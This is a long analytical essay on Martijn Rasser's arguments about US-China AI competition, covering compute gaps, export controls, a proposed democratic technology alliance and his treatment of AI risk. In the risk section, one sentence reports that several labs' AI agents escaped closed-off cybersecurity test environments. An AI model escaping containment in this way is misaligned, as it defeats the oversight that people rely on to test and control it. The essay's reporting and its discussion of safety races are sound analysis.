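# Martijn Rasser on US-China AI competition and the stakes of technological leadership

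## Rasser's career and the argument that technology decides power

Martijn Rasser is a technology-policy analyst and former CIA officer who writes about US-Chinese competition over artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. He argues that leadership in these technologies will decide which countries hold economic, military and political power in this century, and that the United States and other democracies must therefore stay ahead of China. Technological leadership here means a country's edge in inventing, improving and deploying technologies to compete economically and secure its interests. Much of the dispute over his argument is about how much deployment matters relative to invention and improvement.

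Rasser studied anthropology at Bates College and security studies at Georgetown University. At the CIA, he was a senior intelligence officer and analyst who followed foreign emerging technologies and weapons research. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2023 biography, *Martijn Rasser*, also lists posts as senior advisor in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and counterterrorism liaison to a US military unit in Iraq. He then worked in the private sector as chief of staff at the investment research firm Muddy Waters Capital and as director of analysis at Kyndi, an AI start-up. He next joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan Washington think tank, where he led the program on technology and security. He went on to help run Datenna, a company that sells intelligence on China's economy and technology.

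Rasser now works at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), whose *Who We Are*, as it stood in August 2026, lists Rasser as Vice President for Technology Leadership. The employer's listing is the best authority, but other profiles differ. *Martijn Rasser*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gives "senior director for economy", and Rasser's own social-media profile has given "senior advisor". SCSP is a non-profit that recommends policies for American competitiveness. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chairs it, and many of its senior staff came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense. SCSP starts from the conclusion that Rasser's argument is meant to establish, since its *Offset-X Evolved* (2025) gives the organization's aim as to "win the techno-economic competition between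 now and 2030".

### The argument in steps

The compact version is *The United States Needs a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an essay that Rasser published in the magazine Foreign Policy on December 24, 2019, while at CNAS. Ten months earlier the White House had launched its American AI Initiative, and in November the national security commission had issued an interim report. Rasser counted both as progress but wanted a national strategy that would involve the whole of society. The reasoning runs as follows:

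1. Technology is the source of a country's economic, military and political strength.
2. AI matters more than any other emerging technology, because it will change so many activities at once.
3. The countries that lead in a technology shape how the rest of the world uses it.
4. China is a capable rival, and its government's political values are opposed to those of democracies.
5. The American lead is not guaranteed.

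If all five hold, a government that leaves AI to chance risks both its own power and the character of the technology everyone else will use.

Rasser supports the claim that AI is especially important by pointing to how many fields it affects. The essay covers work, farming, teaching, medicine and war, and concludes that leadership in AI "will confer economic, political, and military strength in this century". This argument is sensible, but the essay's language of leadership tends to obscure one of its consequences. If AI brings power because it changes farms, hospitals, factories and armies, then the power should go to the countries that make those changes, which need not include the country whose laboratories have the best model in a given month.

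Technical standards, the shared specifications that let products from different makers work together, best illustrate the claim that leaders in a technology shape how it is used. A country whose firms write the standard gets products designed around its own methods, and its rivals pay to adapt. In an August 2022 piece listed by ITIF, Rasser called for financial help so that American companies could take part in setting international standards. AI models can spread values in a similar way. A model's developers decide which questions it will answer, and anyone who builds on the model inherits those decisions unless they undo them. DW, the German broadcaster, cites a warning about "security shortcomings and censorship" in popular Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

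China's capability and the security of the American lead are factual questions, and there are now seven years of evidence on both. It is harder to show that a country holds power because it leads in AI.

### Why a lead might bring power

The best case for that inference starts with computing power, or compute, meaning the advanced chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee supporting export controls (legal limits on selling specified goods or know-how abroad), Feith (2026) argued that scale is increasingly an advantage in frontier AI. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, and each of these helps with the next. Feith put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of the best from Huawei, China's main supplier, and said the gap could reach 17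 times by 2027. Quantity is a bigger problem for China than quality. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The American figure was about 6.9 million units, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, which puts Huawei's output at roughly 70,000 to 140,000.

An advantage on this scale would matter under any theory of power, since compute is needed both to build models and to run them. Compute also brings in money. The Wire China's *The Sino-U.S. AI Race* (2026) compares the combined quarterly cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, more than $86 billion, with less than $8 billion for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The American companies can use this revenue to pay for their next data centers, which their Chinese competitors will struggle to do.

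Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, has become a more pressing consideration since Rasser wrote. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, places it at the heart of the American debate over technology controls. It could make a seemingly trivial lead decisive, provided that the follower cannot speed up too. Suppose that one country trails another by six months. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If AI systems doing research shorten the doubling time to three months, the same six-month lag becomes a factor of four.

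The argument depends heavily on that proviso. Followers learn from published research and can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nobody knows how far self-improvement will go before chips, energy or slow real-world experiments limit it. Still, this is the version of Rasser's inference that should worry a skeptic, because it does not require a long lead.

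### How large the gap is in 2026

AI depends on a stack of industries, and the leader changes from one to the next, so a single figure for the gap between the United States and China would mislead. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated eight layers of that stack in August 2026 in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. They compared China with the "G7+", the large industrial democracies and their partners, so the ratings somewhat overstate American strength by including that of allies.

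| Layer | Position in August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Critical raw materials | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | Parity |
| Connectivity infrastructure | G7+ slight edge |
| Connected devices | China dominant |
| Digital applications and services | G7+ dominant |

The models, which get most of the public attention, are the one layer where neither side is ahead. "Parity" is probably generous to China for the very best systems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was "only months behind", according to Telecomlive's *‘China is moving incredibly fast,’ Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis warns*.

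Chinese developers have been less confident than headlines about them suggest. At a meeting in Beijing the same month, Justin Lin, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, was asked how likely a Chinese firm was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Liu reported in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Lin answered "below 20 percent" and called even that very optimistic. Lin and Hassabis can both be right, because a country that is good at following but lacks the chips it would need to overtake may stay a few months behind for years.

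The gap between leading Chinese and American models will not necessarily keep closing. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cited a CNBC report that tighter restrictions on access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation could widen it through 2027. Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with no obvious motive to publicize this. The article also includes the Chinese reply that demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips.

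The top rows of the table complicate Rasser's claim that AI matters more than any other emerging technology, because power in this contest also comes from mines and electricity. China's dominance in critical raw materials does not depend on having good AI, and it gives Beijing leverage over countries that have it.

### Diffusion, and whether a short lead is worth much

Chinese policy focuses on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, which is distinct from having the most capable model. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use, and are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities. According to DW, the government's "AI Plus" initiative is meant to embed AI in industry, services, health care and governance, and Beijing has given priority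 to robotics and manufacturing. Datenna's *Insights from the AI + EXPO* (2025), a post by Rasser's former employer, reports that government agencies, hospitals and the military are already rapidly adopting Chinese language models for working use. Datenna sells monitoring of China and so has reason to make the country look formidable, but its account broadly agrees with Chan's.

If two countries are pursuing different goals, the one with the better model has not necessarily won anything the other wanted. An essay from Harvard Kennedy School argues that leadership in frontier models does not by itself produce what a country needs to deploy AI at scale in the physical world: local governments that act on central guidance, state investors who fund applications, manufacturers willing to use robots on the factory floor, and a home market large enough to keep them all in business. This seems right,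 but the list describes the Chinese route. American firms have spread digital technology through cloud services and software subscriptions, and Goujon and colleagues still rate the G7+ as dominant in digital applications and services. China's strength is in connected devices. The evidence therefore shows each side ahead in the kind of deployment its economy was already good at, rather than China winning at diffusion in general.

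Chinese models are also spreading abroad, mainly because many of them are free to download. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or modify it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that most Chinese labs release their models this way and charge far less than global competitors for their high-end products. Low prices attract users, whose work improves the models, which then attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, more than for any other model family. Xi Jinping supports this open approach, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) examines what his strategy implies for competition with the United States.

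The number of derivatives is a weak measure of power. Many are small experiments, and those that become products may earn money for an American or Indian company and nothing for Alibaba. The cloud revenue figures suggest that Chinese firms have so far turned little of this popularity into income. But Rasser's argument was about more than income. If leading countries matter because they shape how the world uses a technology, as he argues, then a cheap model that thousands of foreign developers adopt is a form of leadership, even when an American company charges for access to a better one. The diffusion objection therefore uses one of Rasser's own premises to challenge the usual measures of leadership.

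The other difficulty is that adoption takes time. Suppose a country needs five years to work a new generation of AI into its economy. A six-month lead at the frontier is then a tenth of the adoption period, and a rival that adopts a little faster will more than make up for it. Armies and intelligence agencies may be an exception, since a few hundred trained people can use a new capability without waiting for the rest of the economy. But even they are slow. Anderson and Rasser (2025), in *NATO may be Europe’s best bet for tech at scale*, praise the alliance for acquiring an AI targeting platform from Palantir in only six months, a pace that few European governments could match. A lead of a few months could end before such a purchase was complete.

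A short lead can still matter if the leader keeps renewing it, and the compute gap supports Rasser's case better than any ranking of models does. It is less clear that governments can keep that gap open by law. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends pairing them with sustained investment in domestic innovation. The Harvard Kennedy School essay goes further, arguing that controls have given Chinese firms an acute sense of urgency about building their own technology stack.

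The argument that leading in AI brings power therefore looks sound if the lead is broad, including chips, data centers and widespread use. It is doubtful for a lead in models alone, unless AI self-improvement turns a lead of months into a much larger one.

### What has held up since 2019

Rasser's description of China as a capable rival has held up well. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese start-up, surprised the world with a powerful model, and by August 2026 analysts could rate the two countries level on models. The warning that the American lead was not guaranteed has proved right for models, but not yet for chips or cloud computing, where the lead remains large.

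In 2019 Rasser also pointed to China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment, the machines needed to manufacture semiconductors. This may be the most durable of his claims. According to TechCentral's *China is closing in on US tech lead despite constraints* (2026), China's leading AI researchers said in January 2026 that the lack of advanced chipmaking tools was hobbling the sector. In August *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that compute was scarce in China because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had tightened their rules on exports of this technology. The Dutch firm ASML has restricted sales of its high-end lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The BOFIT review also notes that Chinese companies have responded to the shortage with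 their own innovations. The dependence was a real weakness, but it did not stop China from catching up on models.

Whether AI will confer more power than any other technology is still an open question. The seven years since 2019 are too few for such an effect to show in the balance of power between states, and the AI systems that now matter were at an early stage in 2019.

### Whether the argument has changed

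Rasser's readily available statements from 2024 to 2026 are few and mostly short, and none restates the 2019 case in full. They suggest that his emphasis has changed more than his views. In the NATO op-ed of July 2025, Rasser and Wendy Anderson write that Europe's problem "is not innovation, but scale", and their four proposals concern moving prototypes into service, buying faster, financing growth and coordinating institutions. The op-ed mentions China only in a quotation from a Berlin entrepreneur. Anderson had recently been a senior vice president at Palantir, whose product the op-ed commends. In November 2025 Rasser (2025) wrote on social media that rebuilding the American industrial base at scale "is impossible without robotics & AI". Both pieces are about getting technology into use, which critics of a narrow focus on the best model would also emphasize.

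The same is true of the Task Force on AI and the Future of Work, which SCSP and Nvidia announced in October 2025 and which Rasser welcomed enthusiastically. It focuses on the skills of the American workforce. SCSP and Nvidia will also not always want the same policy, because SCSP is devoted to American leadership and the American government restricts Nvidia's sales to China.

Rasser sounds much the same on China as he did before. When the Netherlands conceded to Beijing in November 2025, he wrote that the Dutch government had "caved, plain and simple" and called it a "big win for Beijing".

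## How Rasser wants democracies to lead

Rasser's strategy cannot work without the Netherlands. Every factory for the most advanced chips needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Rasser has argued since 2019 that the United States cannot protect its lead over China alone. The domestic half of his strategy is mostly about money and people. The foreign half, which is about getting allies to act together, is more ambitious and more doubtful.

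### Research money and skilled immigrants

The domestic half first appeared in *The American AI Century* (2019), a report CNAS published a week before the Foreign Policy essay. Rasser wrote it with Megan Lamberth, Ainikki Riikonen, Chelsea Guo, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote a foreword comparing the task to the space race.

The largest request was for $25 billion a year in federal funding for AI research by fiscal 2025, about five times the starting level. Roughly $4 billion of the initial $5 billion or so was unclassified defense work. The requested $25 billion was still less than 19 percent of what the president had requested for all unclassified research in 2020.

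Rasser and his coauthors wanted public money for high-risk basic research, which companies have little incentive to fund. They also wanted to keep scientists in universities, because professors who leave for industry stop training the next generation. Outspending China was not the main purpose, since American companies were already doing that. Alphabet, IBM, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon together spent $80.5 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2018, against $9.1 billion at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The argument for public research is good, but it now has less to do with who builds the best models. The American advantage in compute comes from corporate data centers, which no plausible federal grant program could match.

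The proposals on immigration were more detailed. Foreign nationals made up more than half of the top AI researchers in the United States, yet the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, had stayed at 85,000 since 2005. Employers filed 199,000 applications in 2018. The authors wanted Congress to raise the cap and remove it for people with advanced degrees. They also proposed a new visa for graduate students in AI. Students who promised to work in the field in the United States for ten years after graduating would receive a conditional green card that did not depend on any one employer.

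This is in some tension with another recommendation, which would let consular officials turn away applicants who showed signs of being an espionage risk, such as funding from the Chinese military. Many of the people the United States most wanted to keep were Chinese, and nearly 87 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the country between 2005 and 2015 planned to stay. To help avoid profiling students by nationality, the authors advised universities and the government to focus on spies' methods and the technologies they seek.

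### A single national strategy

Thirteen months later, Rasser and Lamberth extended the plan from AI to technology in general. In CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021), they complained that the US government had separate strategies for AI, quantum science and 5G wireless networks, with nothing to tie them together. They proposed a national technology strategy, a single framework for technology-related policy on research, talent, trade, security and alliances. Its four pillars are promoting American competitiveness, protecting existing advantages, partnering with allies, and planning for regular revision.

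The first accounts for most of the money. Rasser and Lamberth wanted federal research spending to reach 2 percent of GDP by 2030, up from around 0.7 percent in 2020. They wanted total research spending, public and private, to reach at least 4.5 percent, up from just under 3. Federal spending would rise by 1.3 percentage points and the total by a little over 1.5, so taxpayers would supply far more of the increase than business. In an economy of about $21 trillion, 1.3 points is roughly $270 billion a year, more than ten times the AI budget that Rasser had asked for in 2019. The federal figure was only about 1.2 percent even in 1976, before a long decline.

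The protect pillar combines export controls, help for small firms to defend against hackers, closer screening of visa applicants, and supply chains that depend less on any one place. The plan pillar consists of forecasting offices and scheduled reviews, which is sensible given how often predictions about technology turn out wrong.

Rasser and Lamberth thought the United States needed to lead only in some technologies. It had to have the most advanced capabilities in microelectronics, AI and quantum computing, but in telecommunications and biotechnology it would be enough to rank among the best. In other fields, it could let others go first and then invest in whatever looked promising. It would keep funding basic research in all fields as insurance against surprises.

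Rasser and Lamberth's evidence that governments can do this well comes from American history, and some of it is thin. One example is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip companies formed to recover ground lost to Japan. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 60 percent to under 40. From 1987 the Pentagon's research agency gave SEMATECH about $870 million over eight years, and the companies matched the sum. By the mid-1990s the American industry was a leader again, though Rasser and Lamberth concede that SEMATECH's exact impact is hard to measure. They are probably right that it helped, but it is a small precedent for a program costing hundreds of billions.

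### The technology alliance

The partner pillar is based on an earlier proposal. *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, October 2020) called for a technology alliance, a standing group of technology-leading democracies that would coordinate research, supply chains, export controls and standards. CNAS wrote the report with the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and the Asia-Pacific Initiative in Tokyo. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of SCSP's chair, Eric Schmidt, funded it.

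Rasser's premise is that no democracy has enough of the relevant knowledge and industry to manage alone, and that acting separately hurts them all. When one country stops selling a product to China, a competitor in another country can take the order. When each country tries to bring its own factories home, they all pay for duplicate plants, which cost $10 billion to $20 billion each for advanced chips, and production is still concentrated in one place. When democracies fail to agree on rules for a new technology, China can offer its own. At the launch event (CNAS, *Transcript from Common Code*, 2020), Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute gave the example of Chinese proposals on facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN standards body.

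The founding members would be Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union would have a seat but no vote, and India could join later. To qualify, a country would need a large economy, broad technological ability and a commitment to liberal democracy and human rights. The group would have no treaty and, at first, no headquarters. Heads of government would meet once a year to set direction, and senior officials would meet every quarter. Each member would have one vote, and the group would make decisions by consensus.

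The group's early work would include a jointly funded consortium for chip factories, common controls on chipmaking equipment, and shared information about Chinese efforts to acquire technology. Members would also finance secure digital networks in poorer countries and agree on limits to the use of surveillance technology. Rasser estimated that the first summit would take place about a year after an American president's first phone calls.

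Rasser kept the group small so that it could decide quickly. Arcesati explained that the G7 was unsuitable because it leaves out some leading technology powers and had done little on technology policy. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who gave the keynote at the launch, liked the general idea but warned that selecting individual EU states could weaken the Union. She also warned that a small, agile group might agree but be too small to have a global effect. Rasser took the criticism well and said that the report was a starting point for discussion.

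In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023), Rasser suggested a revised list of 14 countries, adding Finland, India, Israel and Sweden and dropping the EU. Taiwan is on neither list, presumably because most of these governments do not recognize it as a state. This is a serious gap, because an alliance meant to secure the supply of chips would need some way to include Taiwan, which had over 70 percent of contract chip manufacturing according to the 2019 report. In the 2023 testimony, Rasser also faulted another proposed group, the "Chip 4" of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, for lacking the key European countries.

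### Chips, where Rasser changed position

Chips are the best test of Rasser's strategy because he has written about them repeatedly and the American government has since acted. In 2019 Rasser and his coauthors wanted broad joint restrictions on selling China chipmaking equipment, but only "rare and targeted" controls on chips themselves, such as those against Huawei. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 percent of the equipment market, so an agreement among the three governments could close nearly all of it to China.

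Rasser was wary of using export controls more widely. His *Rethinking Export Controls* (CNAS, 2020) warns that American controls date from an era of overwhelming technological dominance and that policymakers often use them as if that era had never ended. In January 2021 Rasser and Lamberth argued that the United States could sell chips to China "without impairing U.S. national security". They reasoned that most chips were commodity items, that sales brought American companies revenue, and that China had less reason to learn to make chips if it could buy them.

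On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted both. Its rule barred selling the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI models, to anyone in China. Factories outside the United States make these chips, so the government claimed authority over any that came from a plant using American equipment. Every chip factory uses some, so all such GPUs fell under American law. The rule also stopped American firms from shipping certain machines for making advanced chips to China, and barred American citizens and companies from servicing such machines there without a license.

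Two months later, Rasser and Wolf (2022) backed the rule in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*. Kevin Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. The two wrote that, despite some flaws, the administration had got "the scope, scale, and, critically, the timing right".

The argument against that timing is that a ban in 2022 used up leverage that was still growing. The compute needed for the final training run of an AI model was doubling about every ten months. If that continued for five years, a leading model would need 64 times as much compute. If China still relied on American chips by then, it would have far more to lose from a ban. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could forecast this reliably, least of all for a country that hides its progress. Researchers were also looking for methods that needed less compute, and if they succeeded, the leverage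 would shrink.

The point about forecasting is sound. The point about methods that need less compute also counts against the ban, since Chinese developers could use those methods to get around it. Something like this seems to have happened, given how far Chinese models have caught up despite the shortage of compute. The ban may still have held Chinese developers back, since they would presumably have done more with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

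Rasser and Wolf also addressed Rasser's earlier worry that a ban would push China to make its own chips. They accepted that a ban would make China more eager to do so, but argued that "China cannot will its way to autarky". Beijing had missed the production targets it set in 2015, corruption had damaged the industry, and China lacked tools, parts and skilled people that money alone could not buy.

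Rasser's view changed on advanced chips, but not on equipment or the need for allies. He did not present this as a reversal, and the two positions are partly compatible, since the 2022 ban covered a narrow class of powerful chips and the 2021 argument was mainly about commodity ones. But the earlier exception was for companies with links to the Chinese military, whereas the new rule applied to every buyer in China. Two reasons for the shift stand out in the article. GPUs had become central to AI, and Nvidia had just released a much better one, the H100. Chinese policy also requires commercial technology to serve military modernization, so Rasser and Wolf no longer thought a commercial sale could be kept separate from a military one.

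Setting the threshold was difficult from the start. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which computed about as fast as its A100 but fell just below the threshold because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In December 2022 Rasser saw "ample reason" to expect the administration to achieve most of its aims, but in testimony in April 2023 described the longer-term effect as "less clear". Chinese organizations were already renting restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services. Rasser wanted Congress to help tighten the rules for checking cloud customers' identities, and mentioned research into chips that would shut down if used without authorization.

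### Whether allies would go along

The October 2022 rule also departed from Rasser's method, because Washington acted first and asked its allies to follow. He told the commission that this was "not a sustainable way of operating" and proposed a new multilateral system of controls. The four current systems are meant to stop the spread of weapons, not to manage technological competition. Russia belongs to three of them and can block changes, because they work by consensus. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025), a Washington think tank, similarly found the existing system too slow and inflexible for controls of this kind, and judged that American success depended on whether allies could act outside it.

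The main objection to the plan is that allies compete with one another commercially. Kylie Atwood of CNN, who moderated the launch of *Common Code*, suggested to Rasser that governments would sign up to common principles and then worry about their bottom lines, each wanting the research and the factories at home. Rasser admitted that the work would be difficult and expensive and that companies would have to make some short-term sacrifices. But he argued that no country could solve these problems alone, that spare capacity for emergencies only makes economic sense if several countries share the cost, and that members would be much stronger in 10 or 20 years.

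This shows that the members would gain as a group, but not that each would gain more by keeping to the agreement than by quietly selling to China while the others held back. Rasser and Wolf's figures for Dutch companies show why a member might be tempted to sell. ASM International, which makes equipment for chip factories, earned about 16 percent of its $1.7 billion revenue in China and expected the American controls to cut those sales by 40 percent, a loss of about $110 million, or 6 percent of its revenue. ASML, the larger Dutch firm, earned nearly 15 percent of its revenue in China, where its sales had doubled in two years. ASM International and Japan's Tokyo Electron could have built substitutes for some of the banned American machines within months.

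The alliance's design does little to reduce this temptation. Without a treaty, a member that broke with the group would face no set penalty, and under a consensus rule any member could veto a control that hurt its industry. Rasser objected to consensus when it gave Russia a veto. An alliance of democracies would exclude Russia, but a Dutch government protecting ASML could still block a decision.

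Rasser and Wolf had a more practical answer than the one Rasser gave in 2020. They suggested that ASML and ASM International could make up for lost Chinese sales by equipping new factories in the United States, and that Washington should share more of its intelligence on Chinese weapons programs. The second suggestion assumes that allies hold back because they do not see the danger. Rasser came to favor this explanation, and in the testimony he called differing views of China the "fundamental hurdle". Lost sales and differing views probably both explain the reluctance of the Dutch, who had long agreed to withhold ASML's most advanced machines but did not regard ordinary commercial tools as a threat.

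Events have partly supported Rasser. By April 2023 American officials had persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment too, so commercial interest did not prevent cooperation. Sustaining that cooperation for decades is harder. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc. Lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect, and CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The concession to Beijing that Rasser condemned in November 2025 suggests that the Dutch government, at least, still gives in to pressure.

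### What became of the proposals

The recommendations on chips had the most success. In 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion in incentives for new factories. That went well beyond the 2019 report, which had recommended help with re-equipping existing factories. The three countries also imposed the controls on equipment, although in the reverse of the order Rasser wanted. But in 2025, federal funding for AI research was still far below the $25 billion target.

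In his testimony Rasser summed up the Biden administration's technology policy as "promote, protect, and partner", three of the four pillars from 2021. He chose these labels himself, so the overlap doesn't prove that the pillars influenced the policy. He was still calling for the president to set out a comprehensive strategy and for someone to create the alliance. The administration had instead pursued smaller efforts, including the Quad with Australia, India and Japan and a trade and technology council with the EU. Rasser thought there were too many of these for even the American bureaucracy to manage, and that none of them brought all the important countries together.

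The closest match to the alliance so far is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. Like Rasser's proposal, it is informal, and Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026. Neither is a democracy, so neither could have joined Rasser's proposed group, but both have capital and energy that an AI industry needs. Rasser wanted democratic partners because, he argued, governments under the rule of law will not arbitrarily cut one another off. Pax Silica puts less weight on the risk of being cut off and more on what each member can supply.

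## How Rasser weighed competition against AI risk and governance

Rasser's preference for democratic partners also shaped what he wrote about the dangers of AI. He took the risks seriously and wanted Washington to do more about them, but he looked mainly to the United States and its allies for solutions. He has written much less about risk than about chips or research budgets, and most of his writing on risk dates from 2019 to 2021.

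### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

Rasser most clearly weighed competition against AI risk and governance in a short passage of *The American AI Century*, the 2019 report with the $25 billion research target. He and his coauthors distinguish three kinds of risk there.

Misuse is the unethical use of AI. Rasser and his coauthors were most concerned about authoritarian governments that use AI to watch and control their populations, in some cases with help from American universities and companies. They also mentioned synthetic speech and video, which both artists and people spreading disinformation can use.

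Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unexpected ways, and there are better examples now than there were in 2019. According to Ben Hayum's 2026 CNAS report *Sovereign Agents*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that summer that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the closed-off computer environments used for cybersecurity tests.

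Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and surroundings, and it can occur even when nobody intends harm and nothing malfunctions. For example, once anyone can fake a recording, people may stop trusting genuine ones. The surroundings also affect how people build AI. The authors' example was competition, which could lead to actors "racing to develop the technology first and taking shortcuts on safety". Suppose a company has planned eight weeks of safety tests and learns that a rival will release a similar model in three. It can finish the tests and release second, or skip five weeks of them, and the rival may be weighing the same choice.

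This warning is a little odd in a report about how the United States can stay first. It also applies beyond China, since "actors" could be governments or companies, and the description fits one American laboratory trying to beat another just as well.

Rasser does not appear to have written about loss of human control over AI, in which people could no longer correct or shut down a highly capable system. The accident category is broad enough to include this risk, but the 2019 passage does not mention it. The report notes that Russia and others want autonomous robotic weapons to replace soldiers, but that is a different worry because those governments would be giving up control on purpose. Most of Rasser's writing on AI risk came before ChatGPT, when fewer people in Washington were discussing the subject, so his silence is very weak evidence of his view.

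### Norms, standards and measurement

The 2019 report's remedy was for the United States to lead, alongside other democracies, in deciding how people should use AI. In the foreword, Work gave this as a reason for wanting to lead in AI.

The report makes three recommendations on norms, meaning shared expectations about acceptable use: the United States should set an example in its own use of AI, work with allies to spread responsible practices, and update its export controls so that American research does not support human rights abuses. Facial recognition software that unlocks a phone can also pick a protester out of a crowd, and a university or company that shares it may not know which use the recipient intends.

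Rasser and his co-authors wanted the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, to have a subcommittee dedicated to AI standards and measurement. Standards matter for preventing accidents because a rule that a medical AI system must be reliable means little until people agree on how to test reliability and what score is good enough. They also proposed a permanent office to track AI progress around the world, so that new capabilities would not catch the government by surprise.

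The export rules address misuse and the work on measurement addresses accidents, but none of the report's main recommendations directly addresses the pressure to cut corners. Norms might help a little, since companies are more willing to test if they expect their competitors to test too. But a norm without a penalty is weakest when developers gain most from breaking it, which is when two of them are nearly level.

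There was some early evidence that norms could spread. The United States and other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, had adopted principles for AI. In *Rising to the China Challenge*, Ratner, Kliman and colleagues (2019) noted that several Chinese organizations had since published AI principles similar to those circulating elsewhere, which they saw as "some degree of norm transfer to China". I would not put much weight on that, because publishing principles takes almost no effort. Ratner and colleagues seem to have recognized the problem, since they thought it equally important for democracies to show responsible use in practice.

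### What Rasser proposed to do with China

*The American AI Century* calls work on making AI safe, transparent and reliable "especially well suited to broad international research cooperation". Its authors suggested staff exchanges, joint research centers and prize competitions. The partners they named were the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, along with AI researchers in Toronto. They counted all of these countries, and Canada, as American allies or partners. They did not extend their reasoning to China, though it would seem to apply there too, since a failure in a widely used Chinese system could hurt people in many countries.

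Rasser saw some benefit in working with China. In CNAS's *The China Challenge* (2019), an essay published that same month, Rasser, Elizabeth Rosenberg and Paul Scharre wrote that the United States gained from trade, linked supply chains, some Chinese investment, and exchanges of students and experts. But they wanted Washington to write norms for AI with allies and then export them.

The slides for a June 2020 talk, *Tackling the Technology Competition with China*, include a list of "Proposed Areas for Cooperation and Collaboration" among democracies. It covers rare earth elements, new chip factories, open designs for 5G networks, and limits on selling China chipmaking equipment. AI safety is not on the list, even though Rasser rated China as level or ahead in AI, which would make China's safety practices matter more.

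Rasser came closest to proposing safety work with China in *Rising to the China Challenge*, an assessment required by Congress, of which he was one of 13 lead authors. Ratner and colleagues recommended that American officials engage China on norms for emerging technologies, including AI, wherever they had the opportunity. They argued that this was in America's own interest because China's use of these technologies would affect everyone. They also wanted to exempt standards meetings from export controls, so that Americans could keep participating when blacklisted Chinese organizations attended.

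This still falls short of joint safety research. Ratner and colleagues singled out three areas for possible cooperation with Beijing: climate and energy, public health, and nonproliferation. It is also unclear how far the idea was Rasser's, because his essay with Rosenberg and Scharre makes a nearly identical recommendation on norms but without the part about engaging China.

Rasser seems neither to have proposed nor opposed working with China on AI safety. *Rising to the China Challenge* offers one possible reason to wait. It predicts that long-term stability will first require a period of more intense competition, after which a stronger United States could reach a new balance with Beijing. That order makes sense for trade disputes but is riskier for AI, because a serious accident could happen during the competitive period.

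The United States can compete with China and still talk to it about safety. In March 2025, CNAS recommended both regular engagement with China on AI security and faster military adoption of AI in the same set of proposals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) proposes choosing topics by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. Under these criteria, research that makes AI more reliable could be a poor choice because it would also make weapons more reliable. Agreeing on a format for reporting accidents would reveal much less.

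### What winning would mean

Rasser discussed the purpose of the competition in *The Missing Context in America's Competition with China*, an essay the magazine Inkstick published in August 2021. It begins at a conference lunch buffet, where a colleague from another think tank asked him what winning would look like and when the United States could say it had won.

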